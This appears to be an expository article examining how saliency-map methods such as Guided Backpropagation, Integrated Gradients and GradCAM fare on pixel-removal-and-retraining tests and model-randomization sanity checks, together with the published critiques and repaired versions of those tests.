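Hooker and colleagues had already objected to removal tests of this kind in 2018. They argued that a network trained only on intact photographs may fail on a damaged one because it differs from the training images, not because important information is missing. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

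This is why they retrained the network in their comparison with the Sobel filter. They replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average color and trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. The table shows these networks' accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest deletions, where lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet, 10% deleted | ImageNet, 90% deleted | Birds, 10% deleted | Birds, 90% deleted | Food, 10% deleted | Food, 90% deleted |
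|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 63.53 | 60.11 | 38.12 | 80.66 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 65.94 | 59.73 | 44.33 | 81.17 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 66.75 | 62.12 | 56.08 | 83.79 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 68.20 | 64.79 | 60.30 | 84.01 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 70.38 | 58.47 | 59.76 | 80.06 | 75.69 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation are no better than a random ranking. This is clearly true of Guided Backpropagation when many pixels are deleted. But when only 10% are deleted, it has the best result of the five rankings in all three datasets, although it beats the random ranking by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. It also beats the Sobel filter at 10% and 50% in every dataset, contrary to the paper's summary, but loses to it at 70% and 90%.

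Oddly, the new networks were more accurate on the bird pictures when more pixels were deleted. They reached 55.47% accuracy with half the pixels deleted and 59.76% with 90% deleted.

The signs of the scores probably explain this. The ranking runs from the most positive score to the most negative, so the 10% of pixels left after the largest deletion have the most negative scores. These pixels still matter in a Guided Backpropagation map because the map is a sum of first-layer filters, and an edge filter such as (−1, 0, 1) puts a positive score on one side of an edge and a negative score on the other. After the positive side is deleted, a new network can still detect the outline from the negative side.

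Hooker and colleagues also squared the scores before ranking them, so that only their size counted. This improved Guided Backpropagation's result with 90% of the pixels deleted by 8.43 points, and all three methods then did slightly better than the random ranking. The result improved far more when they averaged squared maps over 15 noisy copies of each image. At 90% deletion, this version of Guided Backpropagation reduced accuracy to 15.53% on ImageNet and 5.21% on the birds.

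### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Part of that last improvement may come from the shape of the deleted area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird picture without using a network to choose the pixels. The retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when they deleted scattered random pixels, but 28.2% when they deleted one random rectangle of the same size. A network can fill in isolated gaps from the neighboring pixels, but a rectangle may cover the bird's whole head.

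They then blurred the saliency maps of several methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network. If $A$ is the map, $\tilde A$ the blurred map, $X$ the image and $Z$ the network together with the saliency method, then

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\;\le\; I(Z;A\mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across the methods, the roughness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in the retrained networks' accuracy. In the 2026 version of the paper, Song and colleagues advise researchers to report this roughness along with the accuracy.

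They did not test Guided Backpropagation, but its thin lines put it at a similar disadvantage. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained networks kept their full accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, until 70% of the pixels marked by Guided Backpropagation were gone. GradCAM, whose heatmaps are smooth patches, did much better. The paper's own method matched GradCAM once its maps were smoothed. GradCAM also did best on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which compared it with methods including RectGrad, a stricter variant of Guided Backpropagation.

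The treatment of negative scores is a better explanation than shape for why Guided Backpropagation did worse than randomly chosen pixels. Those pixels are at least as scattered as the lines in its maps, so shape does not explain the result.

### How both results can hold

The blurring test measures how one network reacts, while the retraining test measures how much a new network can still learn from what remains. Suppose a bird's head and wing are each enough to identify the species, and a network uses only the head. A correct map marks the head. Blurring the head ruins that network's prediction, but a new network trained on images with the head removed learns to use the wing and loses little accuracy.

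Hooker and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, and the example shows how far apart the two questions can be. Each data point was a list of 16 numbers,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and its label depended only on whether $z$ was positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ were not zero, so only the first four numbers contained $z$. The noise $\eta$ affected all 16. When the team removed the other 12 numbers first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining and stayed level with it. They count the quick fall as a mistake of the test without retraining.

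But the original model does use those 12 numbers. They contain the same noise as the first four, so the model can subtract it. Removing them lowers the accuracy because the model can no longer subtract the noise correctly. After retraining, the model cancels the noise by comparing the first four numbers with each other. Retraining is therefore the better way to find where the label information is, but it can hide what the original model relied on.

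The two tests also cover different parts of the map. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the 30 patches replaced by Binder and colleagues cover at most 4% or 13% of the image, depending on patch size, whereas Hooker and colleagues deleted up to 90%. Binder and colleagues also used square patches for every method, which removes most of the advantage of smooth maps. Guided Backpropagation beats the gradient and Integrated Gradients in both tests when they are most similar, at a deletion of 10%.

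### Noise and the similarity score

Binder and colleagues argue that the randomization test, not the blurring test, gives the misleading ranking. Their first objection is that noisy maps do well on it. For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, the SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the patches' average brightness and is never more than 1. The other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2c+k}{v_A+v_B+k}.$$

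Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances of the two patches, $k$ is a small constant, and $c$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two patches tend to be bright in the same places. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, the score is lowest when the covariance is zero. The second factor is then

$$\frac{k}{v_A+v_B+k}.$$

With variances of 0.01 and $k = 0.0009$, this is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04, and the whole score cannot be higher. A map of random numbers has zero covariance with any other map on average, so it would pass the test almost perfectly even though it explains nothing.

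Other similarity measures have the same weakness. Rank correlation is zero when the ranks have zero covariance. The squared difference between suitably scaled maps is 2 when the maps are unrelated and have averages near zero, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in the experiments. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies from pixel to pixel much as noise does, which may partly explain its low similarity after randomization.

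This is a sound objection to ranking the gradient above other methods just because its maps change more, but it doesn't justify a map that stays the same. Noise can make two maps look less alike than they should, but it cannot produce the near-perfect similarity of Guided Backpropagation maps when only the upper layers are random. Clean maps can change too. GradCAM's heatmaps are smooth but differ sharply between classes.

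### What random upper layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that even a perfect map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. They write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower layers and $g$ is the randomized upper ones. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is. A correct map therefore gives that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization.

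For example, suppose the lower layers respond to the first two pixels but not to the third. The gradient map might be (0.9, −0.6, 0) with trained upper layers and (−0.3, 0.8, 0) with random ones. The third score correctly stays at zero, and many such pixels make the two maps more similar.

Binder and colleagues illustrate this with LRP maps of a VGG-16 in which they randomized every layer above the 12th, five times. The surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course had low scores before and after randomization, and the outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick remained visible.

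The argument implies a minimum similarity, but Guided Backpropagation maps are far more similar than that. In the example, the first two scores still change. The true gradient multiplies the derivative of $g$ by the derivative of $\phi$, so it always satisfies the condition on ignored pixels, yet it changes when the upper layers do. The lower layers determine which pixels can matter, but not which of them count for or against a class.

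A further theorem concerns pixels that the lower layers do respond to. Take two groups of units in the last untouched layer, $X_L$ with large activations and $X_S$ with small ones, where every large activation is at least $K$ times every small one. A unit above them adds up their activations with random Gaussian weights. If the large group's contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

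$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right).$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. Regions with strong activations therefore tend to dominate the output even after randomization, and a good map should still mark them.

Binder and colleagues get from the activations to the maps by assuming that an input that contributes more to a unit also gets a higher score. They prove this for gradient times input, Shapley values and a form of LRP, but it isn't true of Guided Backpropagation. If one input has activation 10 and weight 0.1, and another has activation 1 and weight 0.5, they contribute 1 and 0.5 to the unit above. When that unit receives a value of 1 from the layer above it, Guided Backpropagation passes down 0.1 and 0.5, so the smaller contributor gets the larger score. The theorem therefore does not explain the similar persistent structures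 that Binder and colleagues observe in Guided Backpropagation maps.

Their last argument concerns skip connections. In a ResNet-34, they randomized one convolutional layer at a time and compared the scores for all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated, because the skip connection carries much of the signal around the random layer. If the network's output hardly changes, its map shouldn't change much either. In symbols, the network is approximately

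$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x),$$

where only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta_R$, and the map of $B$ should stay the same.

This is a good reason not to demand a completely new map after randomizing one layer inside such a block. It doesn't apply to VGG-16, which has no skip connections, or to the last dense layer of a ResNet, which no skip connection bypasses. Extending the argument from outputs to maps also requires that the map of a sum equal the sum of the maps, which isn't true of Guided Backpropagation. In a later experiment with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, as soon as the first layer in the sequence was randomized, so a map that stays the same at that point doesn't reflect an unchanged prediction.

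### A minimum requirement or a ranking

None of these arguments explains why the map barely changes from one class to another. That comparison uses one trained network and one photograph, with no random weights, so the result can't be due to an implausible network.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its map, but they object to grading methods by how much it changes. In their first version, they write that the similarity score should not "discriminate between two methods that pass the randomization test." In the published version, they drop the reference to passing, say only that the score should serve as a yes-or-no test, and recommend combining different tests.

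Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomization test as a minimum requirement for methods for debugging a model. By that standard, a method that fails the test is unsuitable for debugging, even if it ranks well in comparisons that measure something else.

Guided Backpropagation passes the randomization test if its maps need only depend on some of the weights, but fails if they must depend on the upper layers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also calls the test a necessary condition, but it describes Guided Backpropagation maps as similar "all the way" through the cascade, a claim that Adebayo and colleagues corrected.

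Binder and colleagues also doubt that the test has any practical purpose, because nobody deploys a network with random upper layers. However, people often keep a trained network's lower layers and train new upper layers for another task. The original and new networks then differ in exactly the layers that Guided Backpropagation ignores. If the new layers cause a mistake, the map is unlikely to reveal it.

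### Signs, tasks and activation functions

The earliest objection came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018) in *A Note About*, a reply to a workshop paper in which Adebayo and colleagues had reported similar results. They use handwritten digits to defend only Integrated Gradients, a method Sundararajan had helped to develop.

Sundararajan and Taly attribute the apparent insensitivity to two choices. The first was to drop the signs of the scores. Reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer also reverses the signs in the gradient map, so each pixel that counted for a class now counts against it. Without signs, the maps from before and after the change are identical.

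The second choice was to include pixels that must score zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the image and a black baseline, so black pixels score zero for every network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a digit are black. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation of two maps even if their other scores are unrelated. In a simulation with two lists of random positive numbers, the correlation exceeded 0.8 when the same half of the entries was set to zero in both.

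The rank correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell to zero when the signs were restored. It fell to about 0.4 when the signs were ignored and the black pixels were left out. Sundararajan and Taly found nearly the same value, 0.424, when they multiplied the digits by random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image.

Little of this applies to Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't multiply by the image and so has no built-in zeros at black pixels. Reversing the last layer's weights doesn't simply reverse the map, because the backward ReLU then deletes a different set of values. The method's insensitivity to randomization also appears in ordinary photographs, where few pixels are black.

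The result also depends on the kind of data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues ran the cascade on an Inception image classifier and on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Integrated Gradients maps of photographs kept the outlines of the image, but the scores for words became dissimilar to the originals as soon as they randomized the first layer. Each word's score is a sum over many numbers that represent the word, and the positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. When the team left out the multiplication by the input, the SSIM for photographs fell by almost half.

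They also found that a network's activation function affects the quality of its maps. They measured infidelity, which is high when a map poorly predicts how changes in the input affect the output. Infidelity rose steeply after they randomized a few layers of the image classifier, perhaps because the random network's output was less smooth. It dropped when they replaced the ReLUs with Softplus, a function of similar shape without the sharp corner. Some of the change in a map under randomization may therefore come from the map becoming less accurate rather than from different features.

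These findings concern methods that do not modify the rules for computing the gradient. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail for other reasons, citing Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld's objection that the outcome depends on the task applies to Guided Backpropagation, but the gradient changes more on the same tasks.

### Repaired versions of the test

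*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) proposed two modified tests to deal with noise and biased similarity measures. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined both tests with ten saliency methods. It used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet and a small network for images of digits and clothing.

The smooth version removes noise from the maps before comparing them. It adds slight noise to the image 50 times, averages the 50 maps for each network, and computes the SSIM between the two averages. The SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods, as one would expect if noise had made their maps look more different than they were, but it hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation.

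However, the correction was small compared with the differences between methods. The largest gap in SSIM shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so roughly nine-tenths of it remained. Noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

The efficient version uses no similarity measure. It sorts the scores in a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the result,

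$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is low if most pixels have nearly the same score and high if the scores are spread out. The test result is the relative increase from the trained network's map $e$ to the fully random network's map $\hat e$:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

If 90% of the trained map's pixels are in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map is spread evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and the result is about 3.3. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of that network should be more disordered.

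On this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image, so a map that moved from the dog to the cat with the same mix of scores would get a result of zero. Guided Backpropagation may also do well because a random network's map fills in patches of background that a trained network's map leaves blank. This spreads out the scores and raises the entropy, even though the new detail comes from the image.

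Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, for instance whether the ranking of methods stays the same after a tiny change to the image or the weights. The repaired tests were slightly better overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. In some cases, the efficient test ranked a map of random numbers above GradCAM or SmoothGrad.

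### From the top or from the bottom

Binder and colleagues suggested randomizing the lower layers first, because this destroys the strong activations that otherwise persist. Hedström and colleagues tried both orders. The networks' accuracy collapsed equally fast in both, but the maps changed sooner when the lower layers were randomized first. Guided Backpropagation had seemed almost unaffected in the original top-down order, but it clearly responded in the bottom-up order. The ranking of the methods differed only slightly between the two.

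This agrees with the corrected finding that the map depends on the lower layers, but it makes the new order a weaker test of Guided Backpropagation. Once the first layer is random, randomizing the later layers can't show whether the upper layers matter. Of the two orders, only starting from the top isolates the upper layers, which Guided Backpropagation ignores, so the choice of order should depend on which layers are being tested.

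Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods produce maps that change to some degree when the weights are randomized, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights. This is correct for Guided Backpropagation for the network as a whole, but it doesn't overturn the finding about the upper layers.

Researchers still use the test in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier called HiT, randomizing the layers from the top down and comparing the maps with the rank correlation that ignores signs. The similarity was low, which the paper takes as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees." The test can't establish that, because a map of random numbers would also have scored low.
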